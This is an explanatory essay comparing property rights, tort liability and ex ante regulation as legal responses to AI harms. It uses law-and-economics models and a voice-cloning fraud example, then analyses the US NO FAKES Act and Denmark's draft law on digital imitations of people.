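# Choosing Legal Instruments for AI Harms: Property Rights, Torts or Regulation

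## Property rights, torts and safety duties: how the three instruments work

Lawmakers and courts have three main instruments for dealing with harms from artificial intelligence (AI). They can give people a right over the thing at stake, such as a face or a voice, which the holder may license to others or withhold. They can let victims sue for damages after the event. Or they can put safety duties on the companies that build AI systems and have a public authority enforce those duties before anything goes wrong. The harms range from a copied face to a mass catastrophe, so one instrument is unlikely to suit them all.

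All three instruments are much older than AI. Law schools tend to teach them in separate courses, but since the 1970s scholars of law and economics have compared them as alternative ways of making people take account of the harm they cause. The scholars' methods are simple enough to apply to one small case.

### One fraud, three instruments

Suppose a fraudster takes a minute of a woman's speech from videos she has posted online, uploads it to a commercial voice-cloning service, and uses the cloned voice to phone her father. The father hears what sounds like his daughter saying that she has had a car accident and needs $15,000 for a lawyer. He sends the money, and the fraudster disappears. The fourth party is the provider, the company that developed the cloning system and put it on the market.

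A property-like right would protect the daughter. It would hold against everyone, and she could enforce it by giving or withholding consent and by asking a court for an injunction, an order to stop. Because she never agreed to the copy, the fraudster would have infringed her right as soon as he made it, and she would not need to show that anyone lost money. She could also earn from the right, for example by licensing her voice to an audiobook publisher. But the right would not help her father recover his $15,000, because the voice was not his. It could prevent the fraud only if she learned of the clone before the transfer, and she would probably learn of it from her father afterward.

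Tort law would protect the father by letting him seek compensation after his loss. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue and obtain damages. He has a strong claim against the fraudster but cannot find him, so his lawyer will look to the provider. Under negligence, the father must show that the provider failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by letting any customer clone any voice without checking that the speaker agreed, and that this failure led to his loss. Under strict liability, the provider owes him for the harm whether or not it took care, so he has to prove only the harm and its cause. Proving the cause may still be hard, because the loss also depended on a criminal's decision to use the product for fraud.

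An ex ante duty is an obligation, enforced by a public authority, that applies before any harm occurs. A legislature might require every voice-cloning service to have the speaker read out a consent statement and to keep a record of who ordered each clone. If the check works, it prevents the phone call to this father and to thousands of others whom nobody will ever identify. An inspector can act without finding a victim. But a fine goes to the treasury, so if the check fails, the duty by itself gives the father no compensation. Every honest customer also bears some of the cost and inconvenience of the check.

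### Who holds the right, and what protects it

Much of the vocabulary for comparing these remedies comes from Calabresi and Melamed's (1972) article *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, which separated two decisions that lawyers had tended to treat as one. When interests conflict, lawmakers first have to decide who wins, such as a factory that wants to emit smoke or a neighbour who wants clean air. The winner holds an entitlement, an interest that the law protects. Lawmakers then have to decide how strongly, and in what way, to protect it.

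Under a property rule, nobody may take or use the entitlement without the holder's consent. The holder names the price and can refuse any offer. Under a liability rule, other people may infringe the entitlement but must pay damages set by a court or a statute, even if the holder would have asked for more. A rule of inalienability forbids the holder to sell the entitlement, even if she wants to. All three rules can protect the same thing in different circumstances. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a neighbour can get a house only by buying it, the government can take it if it pays compensation, and the owner cannot validly sell it while drunk.

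Their pollution example shows that the two decisions are independent. The neighbours may hold the entitlement to clean air under a property rule (they can stop the factory) or under a liability rule (the factory may pollute and pay them). Or the factory may hold an entitlement to pollute under a property rule, so that the neighbours must buy it out. Writers on nuisance had overlooked the fourth combination, in which the neighbours can force the factory to stop but must compensate it. A government that ordered a company to withdraw a lawful AI product and paid for its losses would be using this fourth arrangement.

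Calabresi and Melamed show why a property rule should not protect everything, using the example of a town that wants to turn a tract of land into a park. The tract's 1,000 owners each value their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total. The 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 for the park, or $10 million in total. The park is worth making, but it may well not get made, because some owners will hold out for a share of the extra $2 million and some townspeople will understate what the park is worth to them and hope that others pay. If the state sets the price and imposes it, the sale goes through. Accidents are a more extreme case, because a motorist cannot bargain in advance with everyone he might run over.

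A similar distinction applies to uses of voices. An advertiser who wants one actor's voice can negotiate with the actor's agent, so a property rule is practical. A company that wants to train a speech model on recordings of a million people faces something closer to the park problem, because it would have to bargain with each of them. It can argue for a liability rule, though the argument may not succeed. The price a court sets is only an estimate, and a person may have reasons for refusing that no market rate reflects. Calabresi and Melamed concede that compensation for land can fall far short of what the land meant to its owner.

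The same article explains why a thief should not simply pay for what he took. Paying an objective value would not show that the thing was worth more to him than to the owner, and he could have negotiated, because he knew what he wanted and whose it was. So the law adds an "undefinable kicker", a penalty above the value of the goods, to stop people from converting property rules into liability rules whenever it suits them. The fraudster with the cloned voice is like the thief. He chose this woman and did not ask her because he knew she would refuse. The provider is more like the motorist, because it can predict that a small share of its customers will commit fraud, but not which ones or against whom. A legal system can sensibly treat the fraudster and the provider differently over the same phone call.

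Consent is also a limited safeguard. If the daughter had sold the fraudster a licence to her voice, she would have no complaint of her own, but her father would be no better protected. Calabresi and Melamed justify some bans on sale on the ground that a bargain between two people can injure others who are too numerous or too scattered to bargain for themselves. They also discuss bans on exculpatory clauses, the contract terms in which a buyer gives up the right to sue. Such a ban combines a liability rule with inalienability, and it benefits injured buyers while uninjured buyers pay a little more for the product.

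### Where the instruments run together

The distinction between property rights and torts is less clear in court. A right over one's likeness looks like property, but its holder enforces it by suing, as a tort victim does. If she gets an injunction before anyone publishes the clip, she has the benefit of a property rule. If millions have already watched it and the judge can only award money, she ends up with roughly what a liability rule would have given her. Statutory damages, a sum per violation that the law fixes and that the infringer owes without proof of the amount of loss, can move the result toward either rule. If legislators set the sum well above the cost of a licence, it acts as the kicker and gives users a reason to ask first. If they set it low, a determined infringer can pay it and go ahead without permission.

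Regulation can also work like property. If nobody may release a product without a licence from an agency, the agency holds a veto much like an owner's and exercises it for the public. Unlike an owner, it must apply published criteria, so it may not refuse out of spite or sell to the highest bidder. Coglianese (2023), in the conference slides *AI Safety and Accountability*, contrasts a regime in which developers must demonstrate safety and win approval before use with one in which the government must show that a tool is unsafe before removing it from the market. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, that choice settles who starts with the entitlement. The public holds it under prior approval, while the developer holds it under recall until the government proves its case. A fine for breaking a safety rule is in effect a fee if it is smaller than the cost of compliance and nothing else follows from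 the breach.

So it is more useful to find out who can refuse, when, and who receives the money than to rely on a statute's label, which is a poor guide to how it will work.

### Suing afterwards or regulating beforehand

The best-known comparison of liability with regulation is by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), a working paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, identified four factors that should decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to administer.

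Differences in knowledge generally favour liability over regulation, because a firm facing a possible lawsuit decides for itself which precautions are worth the money, and it usually knows its own business better than an official does. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell questions how much an authority could know about the chance that a particular backyard tree will damage the garage next door. Firms have less of an advantage where the danger is common knowledge, as with explosives in tunnels, or where judging it takes epidemiologists or ecologists, whom an agency can employ more easily than a firm. AI is a mixed case, since a provider knows best what a consent check would cost and how much it would annoy customers, but a police fraud unit may know better how often cloned voices are used in crimes.

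A firm's ability to pay matters because it cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it would owe. A firm may also escape suit, which Shavell says usually happens for one of three reasons. The harm may be spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue. It may surface only years later, when the evidence is stale or the firm is gone. Or nobody may be able to trace it to its source. Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, adds a reason particular to AI. Developers keep changing their systems, so by the time a case starts, the system may no longer produce the harmful output.

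Liability has a built-in advantage over regulation in administrative cost because courts act only after harm has happened, while inspectors must check the careful and the careless alike. If proper care eliminated a type of accident, the threat of liability would cost nothing to administer, but inspections would still cost money. Sarel thinks the gap is wider for AI because developers can move their servers abroad and each country is tempted to leave the effort of regulating to others. However, a contested injury trial with expert witnesses is expensive, and if 100,000 people each lose $300, they will not each go to trial.

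Scholars who apply Shavell's four factors to AI disagree, mostly because they have harms of different sizes in mind. Sarel concluded that three of the factors tended to favour liability for ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, and that the fourth, escape from suit, was doubtful. His main example was a lawyer who relies on the chatbot and lets a client down, which causes a moderate loss to an obvious victim. He accepted that the balance would shift if harm spread quickly through the public. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) considers systems that evolve in ways their designers did not intend. It doubts that the people and companies involved could pay for the resulting harm, and favours safety regulation in advance.

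### The arithmetic of a firm that will not pay in full

The size of the harm does its damage through a simple calculation. In Shavell's model, society wants a firm to choose the level of spending on care, *x*, that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*

where *h* is the harm and *p*(*x*) is the chance of it, which falls as care rises. The firm, looking only at its own costs under strict liability, minimises

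*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that someone sues it successfully and *y* is what it owns. If a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay, the two expressions are the same, and liability alone produces the right amount of care. Otherwise the firm acts as though the harm were smaller than it is.

A precaution that costs $4 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 1% to 0.5% saves $5 million a year in expected harm, so it is worth taking. A firm that would have to pay the full $1 billion would save that $5 million itself, so it would take the precaution. A firm with $200 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution would save it only $1 million a year (0.5% of $200 million), and it would decline. A firm with ample money would also decline if it expected to pay for only half of the harm, because half of the victims would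 never trace the harm to it or never sue. The precaution would then save it only $2.5 million a year. Requiring firms to hold more capital would not change this last firm's decision.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a shortage of assets weakens a firm's incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, the precaution only halves the chance of paying. Under negligence, a firm that has taken due care owes nothing even if an accident happens, so the precaution removes its entire expected liability. With the same figures, and assuming that due care includes this precaution, the yearly savings are as follows:

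| Firm | What it would pay if the harm happened | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in full | $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million |
| Has only $200 million | $200 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Solvent, pays for half | $500 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |

If the precaution costs $4 million, strict liability makes it worthwhile only for the firm that pays in full. Negligence also makes it worthwhile for the solvent firm that pays for half. The firm with $200 million would need assets of more than $400 million for the precaution to be worthwhile under negligence, and more than $800 million under strict liability. The negligence column rests on the optimistic assumption that a court can tell which precaution a careful firm would have taken and notice that this firm omitted it. With a new kind of AI system, the claimant's lawyers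 may struggle to establish either, which strict liability doesn't require them to do.

A firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause also has too much incentive to engage in a risky activity. In the example, the activity costs society at least $9 million a year, $4 million for the precaution and $5 million for the remaining risk. The firm with $200 million skips the precaution and faces an expected bill of $2 million, so it will carry on if its profit exceeds that. Shavell's illustration was an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such firms won't necessarily buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 who buys cover for a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim, which is one reason some lawmakers make insurance compulsory.

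Large companies can be judgment-proof too, because the problem depends on the ratio of a company's assets to the harm it could cause. A company with $100 billion could not fully pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, just as a firm with $200 million could not fully pay for a billion-dollar one.

Tort law can fail because a firm cannot pay damages or because it is not caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticise earlier writers for treating the terms for these two problems, "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant", as synonyms. The problems need different remedies. If a solvent firm escapes half the time, a court can in principle double the damages when the firm is caught, which is one argument for punitive damages. This does not work if the firm is already bankrupt, because it cannot pay the extra damages.

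### When the regulator gets it wrong

A regulator can avoid these problems by ordering the $4 million precaution, since the order binds rich and poor firms alike. But the order may do harm if the regulator's estimates are wrong. If the true harm is $400 million and the agency estimates it at $1 billion, the rule makes every firm spend $4 million a year to prevent $2 million in expected harm. If the harm really is $1 billion but the agency wrongly believes that the precaution would cut the annual chance only from 1% to 0.8%, it calculates a saving of $2 million, rejects the rule, and leaves the public facing twice the risk it needed to bear. Either error affects the whole industry, whereas a firm that misjudges its own risk gets only its own precautions wrong.

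Even a well-informed regulator usually has to write one standard for firms that differ. Shavell's companion paper gives a numerical example in which an accident would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the firm, and the regulator cannot tell the firms apart. The best single standard requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. That is the right amount for a firm whose accident would cost $55,000, but too much for safer firms and too little for more dangerous ones. Whether the standard does better than liability depends on how much firms can pay and how likely they are to be sued. Liability does better when firms own $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, while the standard does better when they own $60,000 and face a 50% chance.

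Combining regulation and liability is often best. In the $80,000 case, the regulator can relax the standard to $70, which binds only the firms that would do the least harm, and rely on the threat of lawsuits to push the others further. In the $60,000 case, that threat is too weak to move any firm above $86.12, so adding liability to regulation gains nothing. The second result matters more for catastrophic risks, because the threat of damages loses the most force when harms are very large. However, the model leaves out compensation, and victims may want a right to sue even where it deters nobody.

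The effect of combining regulation and liability also depends on whether the law includes a compliance defence, which protects a company from some or all liability if it has met its regulatory duties. Sarel points out that a full defence gives firms an incentive to "only just comply", even when they could prevent further harm cheaply. In Shavell's example, every firm would then stop at $70, which would remove the reason for a relaxed standard. However, liability on top of regulation raises prices and may drive small developers out, and regulators may become lax if they expect the courts to deter harm. How much weight a compliance defence deserves depends largely on how far one trusts the regulatory standard.

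### What to ask of a particular harm

Four questions sort most cases. The first is whether victims can tell that someone has harmed them and what caused the harm. The father in the phone fraud can trace it at least as far as the fraudster, but a person whose recordings are among a million others in a training set probably cannot trace it at all. The second is whether victims can reach the defendant and whether the defendant can pay. The fraudster is out of reach, while a large cloning service could pay $15,000 many times over. The third is whether the law does anything before the harm occurs. This matters less for a loss of money, which a later payment can more or less make good, than for a death, where it matters a great deal. The fourth is how much the instrument costs the agency and the courts to run, and how much trouble it causes people who were never going to hurt anyone.

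The answers can change when many people are harmed. If ten thousand families lose $15,000 each to voices generated by the same small service, their losses total $150 million. A father who could have collected on his claim alone would then have to share the bankrupt service's assets with the other families.

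## The NO FAKES Act and ownership of a digital replica

American law already gives people some control over commercial uses of their names and faces, through a right of publicity that the states developed one by one. The right got its name in a dispute over baseball cards. In the early 1950s Haelan Laboratories, a chewing gum company, had contracts giving it the exclusive right to use players' photographs. A rival, Topps, signed some of the same players. When Haelan sued, Topps answered that the law protected only a player's privacy, which concerns his own feelings and cannot be transferred. On that view, a player who signed with Haelan had merely promised not to sue it, and Haelan had no right to enforce against a competitor.

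In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), the federal appeals court in New York held that a man has a right in the publicity value of his photograph, separate from his right of privacy, and that he can grant a company the exclusive privilege of publishing it. The dispute was between two companies that wanted to use baseball players' photographs, and no player had complained. Something like a property rule already protected a player's likeness, because advertisers needed his consent. After *Haelan*, a company with an exclusive grant from a player could enforce it against other companies.

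States took up the idea unevenly, and they differ most on protection after death. Indiana protects a person's likeness for 100 years after death and California for 70, while some states offer no protection after death. Generative AI has prompted more state laws. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog on data privacy, lists eight states with laws on AI-made replicas: Tennessee, California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. Some of these laws mainly protect performers, and others cover any identifiable person.

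### What the bill would create

The NO FAKES Act, short for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe, would add a federal right. The Senate has not passed it. The version its sponsors introduced on 20 May 2026 was the bill's fourth appearance in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee then amended it, and the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) gives the amended text.

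The NO FAKES Act would give every person, living or dead, famous or not, a right over digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica is a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as that person. Either the person never performed in the recording or image, or somebody has materially altered the fundamental character of a real performance. The definition excludes remixing and remastering with the copyright holder's permission, and would presumably also exclude cartoons and human impersonators.

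The bill classifies this right as property, but a living person could not sell it. The committee also barred creditors and bankruptcy courts from taking it. The holder could license it, exclusively or not, for up to ten years at a time. An adult would have to sign the licence in person, and the licence would have to include "a reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A licence for someone under 18 would need a court's approval, last at most five years and end when they turned 18. None of these conditions would apply where a collective bargaining agreement on digital replicas governs the licence, so unions could negotiate their own terms. A film that used a replica lawfully could stay in circulation after the licence expired.

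After a person's death, the right would become fully transferable, so heirs could sell it. They would keep it for ten years, renewable in five-year steps until 70 years after the death. To renew, they would need to show authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the last two years of each period and file a notice with the Copyright Office. The committee made renewal easy for performers' estates by counting a film or recording still on sale as use. People who died long ago could also gain protection if their estates registered within 90 days of the law taking effect and could show recent use.

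### Who would pay, and for what

The Act would make people liable for making a replica available to the public without authorisation, but not for creating one. The cloned voice in the phone fraud would probably fall outside the Act, because the fraudster played it to one man. A fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment, posted for anyone to see, would clearly violate it.

A company that sells a replica-making tool would be liable only if it designed the tool primarily to copy specifically identified people without permission, if the tool had little other commercial purpose, or if the company promoted it for that use. A general voice-cloning service would normally meet none of these conditions, and the bill expressly protects such services from liability for what their customers publish. The bill would not require the provider in the phone fraud to check that the speaker had consented.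 The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the bill as outlawing any tool capable of making a replica, but the provision is much narrower.

A platform that received a valid takedown notice would have to remove the replica as soon as feasible to keep its protection from suit. Sites built on user uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the clip's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file, but would have no further duty to monitor. The uploader could send a counter-notice, and the platform could then restore the clip after 14 days unless the complainant had sued. Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields platforms from most suits over their users' posts, would not protect them here, because it has an exception for intellectual property law and the bill is written to count as intellectual property law.

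An individual who broke the law would owe statutory damages of $5,000 per work. A company, or a platform that had tried in good faith to comply, would owe $25,000 per work. A platform that had not tried in good faith would owe $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per work. The claimant could choose instead to recover her actual losses plus the infringer's profits if that came to more. She could also ask for an injunction, and a court that ruled for her would have to award her legal fees.

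For most people, $25,000 is far more than anyone would pay to license their face, so it would act as the "kicker" that Calabresi and Melamed described. A star whose endorsement costs millions would rely on the profits award and the injunction. Neither a star nor an ordinary person would recover much from an anonymous uploader. Most people would use the takedown, so in daily life this property right would work like notice and action, in which someone reports illegal content and the platform decides whether to remove it.

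The bill exempts replicas in news reports if they are relevant to the story. It also exempts them in documentaries and biographical works, even partly fictionalised ones, unless they create the false impression that the person took part. Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody are exempt, as are fleeting uses. These exemptions do not cover sexually explicit replicas, and labelling a replica as AI-generated would not be a defence.

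### An actor and a casino

Suppose a small studio pays $1,500 to scan the face and voice of a 23-year-old actor who has no agent and does not belong to a union. She signs a licence that lets the studio use her digital replica "in audiovisual works and their promotion" for ten years. Three years later, the studio makes an advertisement in which the replica tells viewers how much she wins at an online casino. She is appalled, because her brother ruined himself gambling.

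If the law let her transfer the right to her digital replica outright, and her contract did so, the studio would own that right. It could make the advertisement even if she objected. She could not license a replica to another studio without buying the right back, even if she had since become famous. The studio could resell the right, or lose it to creditors in a bankruptcy. She might have received a higher price at the start, since buyers pay more for a permanent right, but few would pay much for the small chance that an unknown person's replica becomes valuable.

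Under the NO FAKES Act she would still own the right, and the licence would end after ten years. Whether she could stop the advertisement would depend on how specific a court found the contract's phrase "in audiovisual works and their promotion". If the court found it reasonably specific, the studio would have had her authorisation, and the advertisement could keep running after the licence ended. If the court found it too vague, the licence would be invalid and she could seek an injunction and $25,000. She might not get the money, because companies other than platforms are liable only if they know that a replica is unauthorised or wilfully avoid finding out, and they are not liable if they take it down promptly once they know. A studio with a signed contract could say that it had believed the licence was valid until the judge ruled.

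A stricter right would require her agreement to each use and let her withdraw that agreement later, so she could stop the advertisement at once. But a studio would hesitate to fund a film she could pull at any moment, so she might never have earned the $1,500. Denmark's lawmakers had to weigh the same trade-off in their bill on digital imitations.

In tort, she could sue over what the advertisement did to her, arguing that it falsely presents her as a gambler who endorses the casino and that a reasonable person would find this highly offensive. She could not have sold that claim for someone else to use against others. But she would have to prove the false impression and her loss, and an unknown actor can point to few lost jobs. The studio would reply that she had consented, which defeats most privacy claims, so the court would still have to interpret the same six words. The court would also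 be slower to order the advertisement off the air, because American judges are wary of banning speech before a trial.

### Whether a person's likeness should be for sale

Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies the right of publicity, is the best-known critic of the bill's licensing rules. *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control* (Rothman, 2025) welcomed the ban on selling the right during a person's lifetime but argued that long, broad licences would undo much of it. Rothman asked whether "in audio-visual works" would count as a reasonably specific description, and wrote that if it did, the requirement would be "essentially useless". Under such a licence, a person could appear in pornography, saying and doing things she had never knowingly approved. The bill might then weaken the Take It Down Act, the 2025 federal law on intimate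 images published without consent, because the licence would make such images authorised. Rothman also noted that replicas made during the ten years could stay in use afterwards.

The second part of her objection concerns the audience. A viewer who believes the actor really wins at the casino is deceived whether or not the actor was paid. In Rothman's view, the bill makes this worse by treating licensed deception as a lawful use.

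The committee's 2026 text addresses one of Rothman's complaints by requiring a living adult to sign for herself. The 2025 version let an "authorized representative" sign, perhaps without the adult's knowledge, and Rothman noted that many young athletes, singers and models have signed overreaching management contracts. She also wanted the adult to have a lawyer, but the 2026 text does not require this, and its wording about specific uses has not changed.

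Rothman also thinks the bill pushes families to commercialise their dead relatives' likenesses. Heirs can keep control of a likeness for up to 70 years if they exploit it, but lose control after ten if they don't. Because the right would count toward the taxable estate, some families might have to license a relative's replica to pay the tax. The committee's new rule on films and recordings lets a dead actor's family keep the right without commissioning new replicas, but it doesn't help a bus driver's family who want no replica of him made.

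Supporters answer that performers want to license their replicas and should be able to earn from them. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a Senate hearing in May 2025 records a senator praising the country singer Randy Travis's use of AI. Travis lost most of his speech to a stroke, and his label released a new song in 2024 with an AI version of his voice. A record company that invests in a project like that needs lasting permission. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that SAG-AFTRA, the union of actors and broadcasters, gathered more than 16,000 signatures for the bill. The union's members can bargain for better terms than the statute's. But the actor with the casino advertisement has no union, and Rothman warned that even members may be stuck with agreements they signed before they joined.

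A record label with an exclusive contract could also sue in its own name over a fake of its artist, much as Haelan sued over its ballplayers. This would help a singer who cannot afford a lawsuit, but it would also give the label a say in disputes that the singer might prefer to avoid. On the main point, Rothman seems to be right that the bill does not go far enough. If each licence had to name the production or the product, most of the danger to the actor would disappear, though replicas would be less convenient to license.

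### Takedowns and lawful speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects for a different reason. In *Tell Congress* (2026), it argued that the bill would add a new layer of censorship to existing takedown systems. The bill is modelled on copyright law, under which platforms remove material when they receive a complaint and consider the merits later, if at all. EFF called the result a "heckler's veto" and said that a platform that wrongly judged a clip to be satire could face $750,000 per work. That is the maximum, and a platform that had made a good-faith effort to comply would owe $25,000, although it is unclear whether a platform that refused to remove one disputed clip would still qualify for the lower amount.

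Even the lower figure gives platforms a strong reason to delete. Suppose a platform is 90% sure that a clip of a senator is lawful parody, and the senator will certainly sue if it stays up. Leaving it up has an expected cost of $2,500 (10% of $25,000) plus legal fees, while the clip may earn the platform a few dollars. If the platform takes down a lawful clip, it owes the uploader nothing under the bill. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it had an objectively reasonable belief that a clip was not a digital replica. But this limit doesn't cover a reasonable belief that a replica is parody, which is harder to judge.

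The sponsors reply that the bill contains speech exemptions and that the 2026 version adds a counter-notice (*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office). Anyone who knowingly misrepresented a clip would owe at least $25,000 per notice, and failing to consider the exemptions in good faith would count as knowing misrepresentation. Copyright law sets no such minimum, so this improves on the system that EFF has in mind. The counter-notice is a much weaker protection because the uploader must sign in front of a notary, swear under penalty of perjury, give an address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Few people would do all that for a joke, and a satirist who posts under a pseudonym would have to reveal their identity.

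Pseudonymous critics could also lose their anonymity, because a right holder could get a subpoena from a court clerk ordering a platform to identify a user. EFF objected in 2025 that no judge would review the request and that people have used a similar copyright procedure against their critics. The 2026 bill keeps the provision. The applicant must swear that the purpose is to identify a violator, but need not show evidence of a violation.

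Public Knowledge, a Washington group that works on copyright and internet policy, signed the *Letter to Senate Judiciary on NO FAKES Act* and would rather update existing tort and privacy law than create a new property right. Each tort claim targets a particular wrong, such as a false endorsement or a humiliating lie, so most parody is not covered and no list of exemptions is needed. But Section 230 would still shield platforms from most of these claims. If a fake of someone spread across five sites, she might not be able to find the uploader to sue, and tort law would not require the sites to remove it. The bill's supporters have the stronger argument here, unless Congress also amends Section 230.

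Record companies' promise of a single national rule, in MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026), is harder to defend. The bill would displace state claims over replicas in expressive works, but not state laws that existed on 2 January 2025 or state statutes on sexual or election-related replicas. Tennessee's 2024 law would survive beside the federal one, while the bill could displace a law that another state passed a year later. Rothman calls the existing overlap an "identity thicket" and doubts that treating states so unequally is constitutional. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, also told Roll Call that the bill fails to deliver a uniform standard.

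### The bill in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Its sponsors described the vote as unanimous, but four senators (Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, and Democrat Alex Padilla) raised concerns at the meeting, mostly about speech. The tech industry was split. TikTok and YouTube backed the bill, but Roll Call quoted NetChoice's warning of "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content.

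On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the main sponsors of the NO FAKES Act, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether it might cover the AI-generated images that President Trump shares or satire from *The Onion*. Blackburn replied that the bill posed no threat to free speech, and Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who introduced it, called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". No further vote had been reported by early December 2026. Blackburn had also tried to include the bill in a larger package on AI and children's safety, and Cruz told Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic path through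 the Senate. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

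## Denmark's bill on digital imitations of people

Denmark is considering a right similar to the one in the NO FAKES Act, which would let people license replicas of themselves and sue over unauthorised ones, but Danish politicians mainly want people to be able to get fakes taken off social media. On 26 June 2025 the three parties then in government and six others agreed to amend the Copyright Act. According to the text of their agreement, the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025), people would use the new rules primarily to trigger platforms' existing duty under EU law to act on illegal content. Someone who shared a fake would not face a fine or prison.

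### Everyone's face, and a performer's performance

The agreement led to a draft law with two protections, which Denmark sent to the European Commission in 2025 as *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*. Section 73a would prohibit making a realistic digital imitation of anyone's appearance, voice or movements available to the public without that person's consent. It would protect everyone, including foreigners. An imitation is realistic if people could mistake it for the real person. A clip that added discreet fangs or elf ears would probably still be covered, but one that gave the person neon green skin and pink eyes probably would not (both are the ministry's examples). Section 73a would not cover making a fake for private amusement or playing a cloned voice to one person, such as a frightened father, because neither makes the imitation available to the public.

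Danish law already requires performers' consent to record their performances or publish the recordings, but it does not stop anyone from imitating them. Section 65a would also require their consent to publish realistic digital imitations of their performances. The ministry explained in its consultation draft, *Act amending the Copyright Act*, that tribute bands could carry on because the rule covers only digital imitations. The protection would cover only performers who live in the European Economic Area or are nationals of one of its countries.

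The two rights also differ in how far their holders could trade them. Hugenholtz (2026), in *Deepfakes*, describes section 73a as a rule of strict consent and section 65a as a right that performers could license or assign. He is an emeritus professor of intellectual property law at the University of Amsterdam and a critic of the bill. The difference is partial, because the ministry's notes on section 73a would allow people to transfer a consent, and the right to go on using the imitation, by agreement. The notes rule out collective licences, in which an organisation's deal covers people who never joined it.

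The young actor whose scan ended up in a casino advertisement would be safer in Denmark only if Danish courts read a broad consent narrowly. Section 73a sets no time limit on consent, whereas the American bill limits it to ten years. She might do better under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets people withdraw consent at any time, but the studio could reply that it was using her data to perform a contract and did not rely on her consent.

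Both protections would last until 50 years after the person's death. Relatives would not have to register anything or keep the likeness in commercial use, so ordinary people's families would have the same protection as celebrities' families. The ministry justified section 73a's long term by saying that fakes of the dead can offend their survivors and that people can use them to spread misinformation.

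Section 73a would not cover imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, unless they amounted to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry says these include life, health, privacy, reputation and property. A comedian could publish a realistic fake of the health minister to mock hospital food prices. If the fake minister told diabetics to stop taking insulin, and viewers could not tell that it was a joke, the comedian would probably need the real minister's consent. News organisations could also show a fake when reporting on current events.

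### How a complaint would work

Suppose a nurse in Copenhagen finds a video on a large platform in which she seems to say that her hospital hides its infection figures. She never said it, and she does not know who made the video.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, governs what happens once somebody complains about content. Other EU laws and the member states determine what content is illegal. Under Article 16 of the DSA, any service that hosts users' content must let people report illegal material electronically. The nurse has to give the video's address, her name and email, a statement that she is acting in good faith, and the reasons why the video is illegal. Karttunen, in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a research note for members of the European Parliament, notes that these reasons must be precise and properly substantiated.

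At present the nurse would struggle with them. She could cite the Danish offence of identity theft, but it requires intent and covers only improper manipulation. If she cited defamation, the platform would have to judge whether the video attacks her honour. If she cited the GDPR, the platform would have to weigh her privacy against the uploader's freedom of expression. Marketing law would not help, because nobody is selling anything. With section 73a in force, she could write that the video is a digital imitation of her, that viewers could take it for real, and that she did not agree to it. She would not need to prove a motive or a loss.

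The simpler ground matters because, under the DSA, a platform is generally not liable for what users post until it knows that the content is illegal. A notice gives it that knowledge only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A reviewer can check most of the nurse's claim in a few minutes by watching the clip, but must take her word that she never consented.

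The platform must then confirm that it has received the notice, decide without undue delay and tell her the outcome. The DSA sets no deadline in hours. If the platform removes the video, it must give the uploader its reasons, and he can contest the decision through the platform's complaints system, without the notary that the American bill would require. If the platform refuses, the nurse can use the same system, go to an out-of-court dispute body, or ask a Danish court to order removal. The Danish regulator or the European Commission can fine a platform that ignores notices.

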